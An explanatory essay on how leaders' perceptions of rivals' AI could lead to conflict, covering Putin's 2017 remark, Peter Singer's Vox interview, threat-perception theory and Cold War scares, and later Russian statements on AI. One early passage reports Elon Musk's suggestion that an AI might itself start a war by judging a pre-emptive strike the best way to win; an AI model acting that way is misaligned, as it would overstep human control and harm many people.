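# How states' perceptions and fears of each other's AI could lead to conflict

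## What is the claim that most leaders see AI as Putin does?

States, above all the United States and China, are competing over artificial intelligence (AI), and whether this leads to conflict depends on both the technology and what national leaders believe. A government that expects AI to bring its rival some extra economic growth will behave differently from one that expects AI to make its rival master of the world, even if the rival and the AI are the same. Political scientists have several theories of how leaders come to see another state as a threat, most of them much older than AI.

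The claim comes from an interview that the news site Vox published in September 2017 with Peter W. Singer, a strategist at the American think tank New America. Two weeks earlier, Vladimir Putin, Russia's president, had told an audience of students that the leader in AI would rule the world. Singer doubted this. The interviewer replied that talking about the potential for conflict means talking about "perceptions and fears among states", and added, "I suspect most leaders see this the way Putin does." Singer did not dispute this, and answered that nations were assuming that whoever gets AI will have an advantage. *The rise of AI is sparking an international arms race*, from gotcha!, reproduces the interview.

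### What Putin told the students

Putin spoke on 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, at a televised "open lesson" in Yaroslavl. The Kremlin expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch online, according to Gant News. His opening remarks, in the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), are about keeping up with other countries and do not mention AI. He told the children that other countries had far more people than Russia, or better technology and administration, and that Russia would need "qualitatively new advances" to keep its sovereignty. He said he was talking about competitors, not enemies.

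Later in the event, Putin said that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", a sentence that was widely reported. He also said that AI offered colossal opportunities, but also threats that were hard to predict. AP's *Putin: Leader in artificial intelligence will rule world* (2017) reports him saying that it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a "monopolist position", and that Russia would be ready to share its know-how with others. The Moscow Times' *Musk Responds to Putin AI Predictions on Global Dominance* reports that he compared this to Russia's sharing of atomic and nuclear technology. It also reports his forecast that drones would fight the wars of the near future, and that a side whose drones had lost would have to surrender. He concluded that Russia had to begin work at once so as not to wait "in the back of the line".

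Some outlets reported Putin's remarks as a Russian plan to take over the world with AI. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, pointed out that Putin had said nothing of the kind. Read in full, the remarks sound more like those of a president who fears that his country will fall behind. His promise to share still deserves some suspicion. It committed him to nothing unless Russia took the lead, and he had just told the children how many advantages other countries had. The nuclear comparison is also less generous than it sounds, because Russia builds power reactors abroad but does not share its weapon designs.

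The famous sentence is also ambiguous. AP's translation has "the one who becomes the leader", which could be a company or even a person. Gant News took it to mean a country. So does TASS's *President Putin's key statements at AI Journey conference*, a summary of the November 2026 speech in which Putin said that having the latest AI no longer guarantees technological superiority. The identity of the "one" matters a good deal for Singer.

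Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, replied on Twitter that he thought national competition for AI superiority was the "most likely cause of WW3". He added that an AI might start the war itself if it judged a pre-emptive strike the most likely way to win (Gajanan, 2017, *Elon Musk Believes This Will Be the Most Likely Cause of World War III*).

### The argument in the interview

The Vox interviewer thought Putin "mostly right" and asked whether Singer doubted it. Singer, who had already remarked that he did not turn to "former KGB agents for analysis of technology", said that building a powerful AI does not by itself let anyone rule. How far the AI turns into actual power depends on how people use it and what resources it has. Singer also could not say who would own it. Some people argued that only the most powerful governments could build such an AI, and others that private companies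 would make the breakthroughs and the technology would spread widely. He compared AI to the printing press, which was always going to change the world, though nobody could have known at the start whom it would empower.

Then comes the turn, and the interviewer makes it: whether or not Putin is right about AI, other leaders may agree with him. Singer takes up the point and describes how states act on what they assume. Laid out in order, the argument that the two build between them in the Vox interview runs roughly as follows:

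1. Whether states come into conflict depends on their perceptions and fears.
2. Most leaders, the interviewer suspects, see AI the way Putin does.
3. States, Singer answers, act on the assumption that whoever gets AI will have an advantage, and that they must be first or, failing that, "rapidly there second".
4. The competition that follows leaves each competitor feeling less secure.
5. While the technology is new and poorly understood, people want to strike first, to make use of an advantage they think they have.

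The interviewer offers no evidence for step 2, and acknowledges this with the word "suspect". Singer does not explicitly endorse the suspicion, but he does not challenge it either. He replies in step 3 with a claim about how "the nations of the world" behave, and cites the massive investment by the United States and China. But governments invest heavily in many technologies that they expect to be merely useful or profitable. Two of the three forces that Singer says are driving the race, science and capitalism, would produce investment whatever presidents believed about ruling the world.

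Singer also attributes a weaker belief to most leaders than the one Putin expressed. Putin said that the leader in AI would rule the world, whereas Singer's leaders think that the winner "will have an advantage". Almost any minister would agree with that, but hardly any would start a war over it. If step 2 attributes only this mild belief to most leaders, it is easy to accept but adds little to the argument. Attributing Putin's stronger belief to them is a large claim about what a great many people think, and in 2017 it rested on a guess.

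Step 4 is Singer's definition of an arms race. The term ordinarily means a competition in which two or more states build up weapons against each other. Singer adds that each side builds up to become safer but ends up feeling less safe. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to feel safer make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for neglecting this idea. It explains the dilemma through misreading. When one nation takes a step it considers defensive, others see aggression, and the result can be a spiral towards a conflict that nobody needed.

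A security dilemma and an arms race can occur separately. A state can set off a security dilemma without buying weapons, for instance by building a very large data centre. Two states can also have an arms race without much of a security dilemma, if one intends to attack and the other has judged this correctly. More information would calm the states in the first case but would not help in the second.

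Some experts reject the term "arms race" for AI. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, the defence analyst Paul Scharre noted that AI made up roughly 1% of the US defence department's budget, and preferred to speak of a competition in adopting AI. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) argues that AI resembles the combustion engine or electricity more than a battleship, so there will be many AI arms races, with blurred lines between civilian and military uses, rather than a single contest between Washington and Beijing. Both are good corrections to the picture of two powers stockpiling AI like warheads, but they are weaker objections to Singer, who cares how secure the competitors feel. A state can feel very insecure about a rival's commercial technology, and AI's small share of the US defence budget is weak evidence about such feelings, since private companies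 pay for most AI development in the United States.

For step 5, Singer argued from history that transition periods are the most dangerous. He cited General Douglas MacArthur, who suggested dropping atomic bombs on China during the Korean War. The case shows that a commander can be tempted to use a new weapon. It is weaker evidence that fear can start a war, because the war was already under way and the United States did not drop the bombs. President Truman dismissed MacArthur in 1951.

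Singer thought nobody could stop the race, but he also thought all the competitors shared some of its risks. He wanted governments and companies to work out norms, and perhaps laws, that would make miscalculation less likely.

### Three questions in one

The claim that most leaders see AI as Putin does can be true even if what Putin said is false. The argument depends on this distinction, which is easy to miss because people who quote the claim tend to confuse three questions: whether the belief is true, whether most leaders hold it, and whether holding it makes conflict more likely.

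Whether Putin's view is true depends heavily on what "AI" covers. If AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, many countries will have it, and the leader will be richer than the others but won't rule them. Even then, the size of the lead is uncertain. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) raises the possibility that armed forces will find it harder than many expect to build on commercial AI. In that case, existing powers such as China and the United States could gain more by moving first, and a country that failed to adapt would lose more.

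Putin's claim is easier to believe the more capable the AI is. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks. By 2025 strategists were debating it by name, as in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the research organisation RAND. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans in nearly every field. (Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general.) Meyer connected Putin's worry about monopoly with a fear that Musk shared with the philosopher Nick Bostrom: the step to superintelligence might come so fast that whoever built the leading system would leave every competing project far behind and hold an inordinate amount of power. The printing press gave no one that kind of lead. Whether AI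 will do so is a question about the technology, which surveying leaders cannot settle.

Whether most leaders see AI as Putin does matters far less for the risk of war than whether a few particular leaders do, because most of the nearly two hundred national governments could neither build the leading AI nor attack a country that did. Leaders may also not believe what they say in public. A president who tells an audience that AI decides the fate of nations may mainly want a bigger budget for AI or, as in Putin's Yaroslavl speech, more children to study science.

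A leader who believes that whoever wins at AI will rule the world, and that his country is losing, might attack. He might also spend more, bargain for a share of the technology while he still has something to offer, or ally with the likely winner and hope for good treatment. The belief raises the stakes of all these choices, but it doesn't by itself explain why a leader would choose to attack.

The argument doesn't depend on whether leaders are right about what AI can do for a rival, but the answer matters to anyone trying to reduce the danger. Accurate information should calm leaders who are exaggerating. If they are right, it will frighten them more, and only a change in the situation itself would help.

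### The three beliefs

Putin's remarks and Singer's reply to the interviewer together yield a view with three parts:

1. Leadership in AI brings dominance.
2. A rival's monopoly on AI is intolerable.
3. One's own state must be first or close behind.

A leader can hold any of these without the others, and the evidence for each is different.

Putin's "ruler of the world" sentence expresses the belief in dominance. Taken literally, it means that the state that leads in AI gains a decisive advantage, a lead in power large enough to impose its will on all other states. That is a very high bar, since the United States could not impose its will on the Soviet Union even when it had the world's only atomic bombs, from 1945 to 1949. Many people who say that AI will "decide" the balance of power probably mean much less than this.

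Putin called a monopoly on AI by anyone strongly undesirable, which is milder than "intolerable". The difference matters because governments take risks to prevent outcomes they find intolerable, rather than just complaining as they do about undesirable ones. A leader can also reject a rival's monopoly without expecting anyone to rule the world, for fear of depending on a foreign supplier who might one day switch the service off.

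The belief about rank comes mostly from Singer's "rapidly there second", though Putin's line about the back of the queue expresses a similar idea. It fits badly with the belief in dominance. If the state that leads in AI rules the world, a close second gains nothing. Second place is worth having only if a close follower can keep the leading state in check, or if several states can share the benefits of AI. So a political leader who would settle for a close second has a strong reason to race but not much reason to attack, because catching up would be enough. The worrying case is a political leader who takes dominance literally and has concluded that his country cannot catch up.

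### Kinds of attack and kinds of conflict

Such a leader would be contemplating a preventive attack, which is an attack made now because the rival is expected to be stronger later. A pre-emptive attack is one made because the rival is believed to be about to strike. A government needs some sign of a coming strike to pre-empt it, such as crews fuelling missiles, but it needs only a forecast to attack preventively, and the victim may have had no plan to attack anybody. An attack motivated by fear of an unfinished AI project would almost always be preventive. People use the two terms interchangeably in everyday speech. The machine in Musk's tweet attacks because attacking is the best way to win, so its attack is not pre-emptive in the strict sense.

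Singer called the temptation to strike first "use-it-or-lose-it". Nuclear strategists usually say this of weapons that an enemy might destroy on the ground, which is a reason for pre-emption. Singer meant that people want to exploit an advantage before it fades, which gives the state that is ahead a motive for preventive attack. The state that is behind can also persuade itself to attack preventively, because its rival is pulling away.

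"Conflict" is a loose word as well, and it covers acts of very different gravity:

- Sabotage is covert damage to a rival's project, for example by an employee who corrupts the data that an AI learns from.
- A cyberattack goes through computer networks to steal, alter or disable something. It can be a means of sabotage, but its target may have nothing to do with AI, such as a power grid.
- Limited strikes are open uses of armed force against chosen targets, such as data centres, without an attempt to conquer or disarm the other state.
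- War is sustained fighting between armed forces.

One of the four kinds of conflict can lead to another. If an attacker burns down a government's data centre, the government does not know whether the attacker means to stop there. But one kind can become more likely without the others doing so. Sabotage is cheap and deniable, so a frightened leader might order it in circumstances where he would never consider war, the only kind that Musk's forecast was about.

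## How do leaders judge whether a rival is a threat?

In *Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma* (1958), the American political scientist J. David Singer described the threat that a leader perceives as a rival's estimated capability multiplied by its estimated intent. Capability is the harm the rival could do, and intent is how inclined it is to do it. Both are estimates, so the leader may be wrong. Robert Jervis, another American political scientist, treated threats in much the same way in *Deterrence and Perception*, as the harm a state can inflict together with the perceived probability that it will.

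### Capability times intent

Suppose that an American official scores other states' capability from 0 to 10 and their intent from 0 to 1, then multiplies the two to measure the threat. Britain has submarines that could destroy many American cities, so it gets 8 for capability. But the official is sure that Britain will never attack, so its intent is 0 and the threat is 8 × 0 = 0. A small, hostile government with no means of hurting America gets 0 × 1, which is also 0. A rival with a capability of 5 and an intent of 0.4 gets 2, making it the only threat of the three. Adding the scores would wrongly rank Britain, with 8, above the rival, with 5.4.

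Intent is much harder to estimate than capability, because satellites can photograph missiles but not plans. Leaders are therefore tempted to infer a rival's intent from its weapons. During the Cold War, according to *When Is Deterrence Necessary?* (Schaub, 2009), American planners estimated their adversaries' intent by analysing their capabilities and adding worst-case scenarios.

Suppose the official stops trying to judge intent directly and sets it at a tenth of each state's capability. A rival with a capability of 4 then has an intent of 0.4 and, under the formula, poses a threat of 1.6. If the rival doubles its arsenal, its capability rises to 8, its intent to 0.8 and the threat to 6.4. The threat quadruples because the official has counted the same missiles twice, once as capability and once as intent. The official would also rate Britain, which has a capability of 8, as exactly as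 threatening as the rival. If the rival bought its missiles because it was afraid, the official will mistake fear for aggression and recommend more American missiles, which the rival's officials can misread in the same way.

Weapons are some evidence of intent. A state that ruins its economy to build an army fit for invading its neighbours probably has a reason, but leaders need other evidence to tell what it is.

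The belief that leadership in AI brings dominance is only about capability. A leader who holds it has to score a rival's future AI far above the top of the official's scale, perhaps at 1,000. Multiplying that by an intent of just 0.01 gives a threat of 10, the highest possible on the official's scale. The leader could therefore be terrified of a rival while believing it will almost certainly behave well.

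### Walt's balance of threat

Stephen Walt, an American scholar of alliances, split the formula into more parts in a 1985 article and in his book *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). He argued that states join forces against whichever state is most threatening, whereas the older balance-of-power theory held that they do so against the strongest. He thought that how threatening a state looks depends on its total power, its distance, its capacity to attack and the intentions that others attribute to it. The Cold War fits his theory well. The United States was richer than the Soviet Union, but most of Western Europe sided with the Americans because the Soviet army was close by and looked capable of invading. Walt later found that threat also explained the alliances of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan better than power did.

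Walt did not say how much each factor counts, so a scholar who already knows how an alliance turned out can nearly always find a factor that explains it. AI also makes some of the factors less informative. Distance offers little protection against a cyberattack, and an AI that finds flaws in software is useful to defenders as well as attackers. Governments therefore learn less from a rival's location and types of weapons, and have to rely more on guesses about its intent.

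### Two models with opposite advice

In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) describes two ways that misjudging a rival's intentions can lead to war. In the spiral model, inspired by the First World War, two states exaggerate each other's hostility and end up fighting although they could have settled their differences. In the deterrence model, inspired by the Second World War, an aggressor starts a war because it underestimates how willing its opponents are to fight.

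MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of course notes on Jervis's work, describes two paths to war, each caused by the policy that would prevent the other. In the spiral model, one government threatens another, expecting better behaviour, but the other becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse. The first government concludes that its threat was too mild and makes a harsher one, until a minor difference has become a confrontation. The remedy is conciliation. In the deterrence model, a government makes a concession, expecting better behaviour, but the other side concludes that threats work and demands more. When the government finally stands firm, the other side does not believe it and goes too far. The remedy is to be unyielding from the start.

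A government deciding whether to make concessions to a rival has to judge whether the rival is an aggressor. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes add that it also matters whether the rival knows it is one. A rival that knows it is taking what does not belong to it will see a concession as weakness, but one that sincerely believes it is in the right may not, even if everybody else thinks its behavior is outrageous. Concessions are also riskier when the rival is strong, because it is more likely to think its threats won them, and when they would help it take more. Advanced computer chips seem to be a concession of that last kind.

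None of this helps a government that cannot tell what its rival wants. Jervis thought that the people who argued over the two models did not really disagree about how states behave. They disagreed about the Soviet Union. Someone who thought Moscow was frightened recommended conciliation, and someone who thought it was greedy recommended firmness. Rising tension does not settle the matter either. The United States and Japan exchanged ever harsher threats and measures in the years before Pearl Harbor, which looks like a spiral, but Jervis argues that these mostly revealed a conflict that was there already. Japan preferred the risk of defeat to giving up its domination of China, and the United States preferred to fight rather than let Japan have it. (Theorists who see war as a failure of bargaining would ask why the two did not strike a deal.)

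Jervis recommended a policy that would not fail disastrously if leaders guessed wrong about a rival. It would combine firmness and a visible willingness to fight with promises and real attention to the other side's interests. He admitted that neither politicians nor academics had worked out how to do this.

### Seeing enemies as worse than they are

*Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) offers a general reason to suspect that governments' fear of rivals is excessive. It draws fourteen hypotheses from history and psychology, one of which is that leaders tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. Another is that they see other states as more centralised and coordinated than they are.

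Both rest on a more basic hypothesis, that people fit new information into what they already believe. Jervis cites an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards with the colours reversed, such as red spades. People took longer to recognise these than ordinary cards, and some at first mistook them for ordinary ones. Jervis thought this habit could be reasonable, because a scientist who abandoned a good theory at every odd result would get nowhere. He also did not think that the people who turned out to be right had been more open-minded. Winston Churchill and Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister who tried to appease Hitler, both fitted each Nazi action into what they already believed about Hitler.

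Leaders also assume that others can see their good intentions. In 1950, as American troops in Korea advanced towards the Yalu River, the border with China, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said there was no danger of China entering the war to defend itself, because the Chinese understood that America was no threat to them. When China did enter the war, Jervis recounts, American leaders attributed this to unremitting hostility, since they believed China had no cause for alarm. Peaceful gestures make less of an impression than hostile ones because they are less dramatic. When the Soviet Union withdrew its troops from Finland after the Second World War, hardly anyone in the West drew conclusions from it.

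Leaders tend to see a rival as united partly because they don't know about its internal quarrels. During the dispute between the United States and Germany over Samoa in the late 1880s, both countries' agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Jervis notes that each government tended to assume that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's were carrying out official policy. Leaders could easily make the same mistake about AI, because companies that a government only partly controls do much of the work.

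Jervis also saw why leaders might prefer to be too suspicious. They may think an unnecessary arms race would do less harm than trusting a hostile state. Suppose a rival is 80% likely to be harmless, arming against a harmless rival does 10 units of harm, and being unprepared for a hostile one does 100. The expected harm is 8 from arming (0.8 × 10) and 20 from not arming (0.2 × 100), so the leader should arm even though the rival is probably harmless.

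Richard Perle, later an American assistant secretary of defense, reasoned roughly that if the Soviet Union was aggressive, the United States would need the weapons, and if it was not, the United States would only have wasted money. He left out the possibility that the weapons might frighten a peaceful rival into becoming dangerous. If that possibility raises the harm from needless arming from 10 to 30, the expected harm from suspicion is 24, and trust is the better choice. So the case for arming as a precaution depends on a guess about whether the rival is frightened, which the leader does not know.

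### What leaders notice and what spies count

While Jervis mostly asked how governments interpret evidence, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo asked which evidence they look at. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), she used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term.

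In theory, a government should pay most attention to actions that a state with the opposite intentions would be less likely to take, such as invading a country or signing a treaty that restricts it. Alternatively, it should watch changes in the size of its rival's forces. Yarhi-Milo found that political leaders did neither consistently. They relied on what they already believed and on their impressions from meeting the other side's leaders, including tone of voice and mood. Chamberlain and his colleagues repeatedly cited Hitler's private assurances, which he could have given whatever he intended. Private meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, did much to change Reagan's mind about Soviet intentions. Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, never changed his mind, though he saw Gorbachev make the same concessions, which a hostile state would have been less likely to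 make.

Intelligence services judged rivals by counting weapons. In the 1930s the British Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, predicted when Germany would want to fight by estimating when its army would be ready. Late in 1937 they thought German generals were unlikely to consider their army strong enough for a land offensive before 1939 or 1940. In April 1938 they judged that Germany would not be prepared for war before January 1942. In November 1938 the British military attaché in Berlin also reasoned from military readiness, but he expected war in the autumn of 1939, when he thought German forces would be most efficient. The same method could thus produce estimates more than two years apart. Germany invaded Poland on 1 September 1939.

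Yarhi-Milo also found circular reasoning in American estimates of the Soviet Union. Analysts assumed something about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, then used those estimates to infer Soviet intentions, sometimes without noticing. This seems not to have misled presidents and their advisers much, because they did not base their conclusions about Soviet intentions on these documents. Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of central intelligence, explained that he had never met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and had to allow that a president who had met him might understand him better.

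These findings are good evidence that different parts of a government perceive the same rival differently. They do not show who was right, because Yarhi-Milo deliberately did not examine that question. She also studied only Western democracies judging dictatorships, because too little is known about the dictatorships' private deliberations. But the findings suggest where disagreement about AI is likely to arise. An intelligence service will find it easier to count a rival's chips and data centres than to work out its intentions, while a president may trust his impressions from meeting the rival's leader.

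### The German atomic bomb

In the Second World War, the Allies had no doubt about Hitler's intent, but they did not know whether he could build an atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin had discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. In the spring of 1942 James Conant, who helped lead the American work, thought the Germans might be as much as a year ahead.

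Germany was nowhere near building an atomic bomb in the Second World War. Early in 1942, the German army concluded that a bomb would not come in time to affect the war. Competing groups of scientists continued small-scale research towards a reactor but never achieved a sustained chain reaction. British intelligence had largely worked this out by early 1944. In November 1944, the Alsos mission, an American team following the advancing armies, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one.

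The Allies had so little information that they reasoned from their own progress and what they knew of German science. They made the natural mistake of imagining a concerted German effort when there were really several quarrelling groups, much as Jervis's hypothesis about unity would predict. Their response is still hard to call unreasonable, because Hitler with an atomic bomb was such a terrible prospect that even a small chance of it justified a large effort.

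But the Manhattan Project continued after the threat of a German bomb had gone. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left in late 1944 when he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb program, and almost nobody joined him. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany's surrender, and dropped two on Japan in August.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s the United States overestimated both Soviet capability and Soviet plans. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which showed it had a rocket powerful enough to carry a warhead across the world. That December, American intelligence analysts expected it to have up to ten prototype intercontinental missiles ready sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959. In 1958 they judged that it could have 100 missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. Critics of President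 Eisenhower spoke of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

In September 1961, the analysts used photographs from the new Corona spy satellites to cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Even that was too high, because the Soviet Union had about four operational missiles of this kind, fewer than the United States had.

Analysts reached the high numbers by asking how many missiles Soviet factories could produce and assuming that Soviet leaders would want about that many. Yarhi-Milo found the same circular reasoning in later estimates, where analysts used an assumption about intent to estimate capability, then treated that estimate as evidence of intent. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made the problem worse by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, which made him look strong, as he intended. The US Air Force, which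 wanted more missiles of its own, believed in larger Soviet numbers than the Army and Navy did.

Better photographs could correct the count of Soviet missiles because launch sites are large, fixed and outdoors. But the corrected count did not reassure both sides. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced American superiority in a speech, letting Khrushchev know that his bluff had failed. Many historians count Soviet nuclear inferiority among Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the following year.

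### The war scare of 1983

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, began Operation RYaN to find out whether the United States and its NATO allies were preparing a surprise nuclear strike. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later described instructions to watch for lights burning late in government buildings and for unusual blood drives. The lights were an ambiguous sign, because officials might also work late on routine tasks such as preparing a budget.

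Relations were bad enough to make such reports believable. In March 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. American missiles were due to arrive in Western Europe in November. The general who commanded Soviet missile defence at the time later compared them to a cocked pistol at Moscow's temple. Also in November, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its headquarters rehearsed the move from conventional and chemical warfare to nuclear strikes.

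Historians disagree about what happened next. Many have accepted that Soviet leaders suspected the exercise was cover for a real attack and considered striking first, which would have been pre-emption in the strict sense. *Operation RYAN, Able Archer 83, and Miscalculation* (Jones, 2008) calls the war scare a dangerous and secret nuclear confrontation. The historian Taylor Downing, quoted in Live Science's *Able Archer* (2022), also considers 1983 "supremely dangerous", but argues that the superpowers nearly went to war over the airliner, when some people in Washington demanded military retaliation.

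*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) uses archives from across the former Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, to argue that it is a myth that Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983, nearly led to nuclear war. RYaN, the Soviet program to detect preparations for a nuclear attack, was far from operational at the time. Soviet-bloc observers watched the exercise calmly, and NATO held similar ones every year. According to Miles, Soviet leaders neither believed that Able Archer was hiding an attack nor considered launching one themselves. Several other historians had already reached similar conclusions from archives and interviews.

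Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, traces how the alarming account of the exercise spread, beginning with Gordievsky. In January 1989 Leonard Perroots, the departing head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, claimed that the two sides had only narrowly avoided war. A year later the board that advises the American president on intelligence found a "genuine belief" among key Soviet leaders that America was seeking a superiority that might lead it to attack suddenly. The board was more careful about the exercise itself, writing that the depth of Soviet concern was "difficult to gauge". When the government declassified the board's report in 2015, many readers took it as confirmation of the near miss.

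Miles has the stronger argument about the exercise. Documents from the Soviet Union and its allies are better evidence of what Soviet leaders feared than American documents, which can show what Americans thought they feared. But even if Miles is right, the Soviet leaders did not necessarily feel safe. In July 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB and Soviet leader from November 1982, told the chief of the East German secret police that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. He said the Americans wanted enough superiority to "declare checkmate against us without starting a war". In June 1983 he told a former American ambassador that war might come through miscalculation. These remarks, which Miles quotes, sound closer to present-day fears about AI than the story of a crisis that could easily have set off a war. Andropov expected to lose to a stronger opponent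 without any fighting, and he could fear that without believing an attack was imminent.

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, concluded that it was a false alarm. Torigian notes that the details are controversial, but that Soviet officers may have distrusted their system because they thought an American attack was politically unlikely. If so, the habit of fitting new information to old beliefs, which is usually blamed for misperception, helped prevent a catastrophe.

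American leaders may also have misread Soviet fear. Some believed at the time that the near miss was real, and Reagan's diaries show that this belief was part of why he sought a steadier relationship with Moscow. On Miles's account the crisis never took place, so Reagan's mistake had a useful result.

### Missed threats and forgotten scares

Other governments have underestimated threats. Until March 1939, Hitler had demanded only areas where Germans lived, which Jervis points out was consistent with either unlimited ambition or a wish to unite all Germans. His takeover of the rest of Czechoslovakia that month could not be explained by a wish to unite Germans, and it convinced the appeasers that they had to stop him. In April 1940, the British and Norwegians detected German ships heading towards Norway but expected them to break out into the Atlantic. The early part of the route was the same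 for both destinations, so the ships' progress seemed to confirm this mistaken expectation.

In November 1941 Washington warned the American commander in Hawaii to expect "hostile action", meaning an attack from outside, but he thought it meant sabotage. Jervis suggests that the government should have assigned someone to argue that Japan would attack Pearl Harbor. He makes a similar point about Cuba in 1962. Soviet ships with very large hatches were riding high in the water, so their cargo was bulky but light, as missiles would be. Only an analyst trying to prove that Moscow would take great risks was likely to notice this.

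Accurate perception would not have prevented war in every one of these cases. Jervis argues that if Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would have fought him earlier and on better terms. Both sides preferred war to the concessions needed for peace.

It therefore matters how often leaders are too afraid and how often they are not afraid enough, but nobody has a good count. Jervis judged in 1968 that leaders seemed to exaggerate hostility more often than they overlooked it, and still thought so in 1988, but this was an impression from reading history, which is a poor sample. A scare that comes to nothing leaves little behind except files, so there may have been many more false alarms than anyone remembers. Well-founded fears can also be missed. If a government correctly suspects its neighbour, strengthens the border and is never attacked, historians may later decide that there was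 nothing to fear, or never write about it at all. The German bomb, the missile gap and Able Archer are famous largely because the fears look exaggerated in hindsight, so they cannot show how common exaggeration is.

Jervis adds that scholars prefer to study conflicts and know little about whether states at peace perceive each other accurately. He suspects that routine and constraint keep most friendly relationships friendly. It can also be hard to tell whether a single judgment was right. A leader who thinks there is a 30% chance of attack is not proved wrong if no attack comes. A state's intentions may remain unknown even when every archive is open. In 1907, two British officials, Eyre Crowe and Thomas Sanderson, argued in writing over whether Germany was a danger to Britain. Eighty years later, Jervis still could not say whether the view that guided British policy was correct.

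## What has Russia's leadership said about AI since 2017?

Since his lesson in Yaroslavl, Putin has grown less sure that the leader in AI will rule the world and more worried that Russia will depend on other countries' AI. He has made many of his remarks about AI at AI Journey, an annual Moscow conference run by the state-owned bank Sber. Fear of dependence can lead a government to spend heavily, but it gives less reason to attack anyone than the belief that the leader in AI will rule the world does, because Russia can reduce its dependence at home.

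### From leader to monopolist

On 30 May 2019 Putin repeated the Yaroslavl line, but spoke of a monopoly in AI where in 2017 he had spoken of a leader. TASS's *Putin notes importance of developing AI technology for quick decisions* (2019) quotes him as saying that if someone could have a monopoly in AI, "they will rule the world". Since a leader can still have a close competitor, the 2019 version makes it easier to be content with second place while believing that AI could bring world dominance. Russia would only have to prevent a monopoly, which it could do by having good AI of its own. Putin drew roughly this conclusion, calling "technological sovereignty" in AI a condition of the country's security and defence.

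The Kremlin's *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), the national strategy that Putin approved in October 2019, does not claim that the leader in AI will rule the world. It complains that a few leading participants in the AI market are trying to secure their dominance and keep others out, but the dominance it describes is commercial. It aims for Russia to become one of the world leaders in AI and warns that neglecting AI would leave the country behind economically and technologically. It describes AGI, which it calls "strong" AI, as a hard scientific problem whose solution could do harm as well as good.

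Military uses soon became more prominent. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) reports that Putin argued in 2020 that AI was a military priority because Russia had to counter American and NATO advantages. In 2022, the defence ministry adopted a concept for using AI in the armed forces.

### The attack on Western "monopoly"

Reuters' *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly* (2023) reports that in November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, Putin warned that the West must not have a monopoly on AI and promised a more ambitious Russian strategy. GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"* quotes him calling foreign "monopoly and domination" of AI "unacceptable and dangerous". In 2017 he had called a monopoly "strongly undesirable", so his opposition to a rival's monopoly had hardened, at least in words.

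But Putin was complaining largely about foreign products used in Russia. The longest sentence GZERO Media quotes is about the dominance of foreign technology "in Russia". Meduza's *'Cancellation in the digital space'* (2023) reports that he called Western models "xenophobic" and accused them of cancelling Russian culture. Such a monopoly is a problem for censors and software companies, and Russia can break it without interfering with foreign data centres.

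By late 2024, Putin was talking about more powerful AI. In a speech on 11 December, published by the Kremlin as *AI Journey international conference* (2024), he said that more and more experts expected "strong" AI, which he described as technologies that surpass humans in key activities. This description goes slightly beyond AGI but possibly falls short of superintelligence. He wanted Russians to be "equal participants in the global race" to create strong AI. Later in the speech he raised the target, saying that Russia must become a world leader in creating AI and in the scale of its use.

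In April 2025 Putin told a commission on the arms industry that the first to use AI in the military sphere would have "huge advantages on the battlefield", according to the Kremlin's *Meeting of the Military-Industrial Commission* (2025). Of his statements after 2019, this comes closest to the belief that leading in AI brings dominance. But he was talking about command systems for an army at war in Ukraine, and huge advantages on the battlefield don't necessarily give a government power beyond it.

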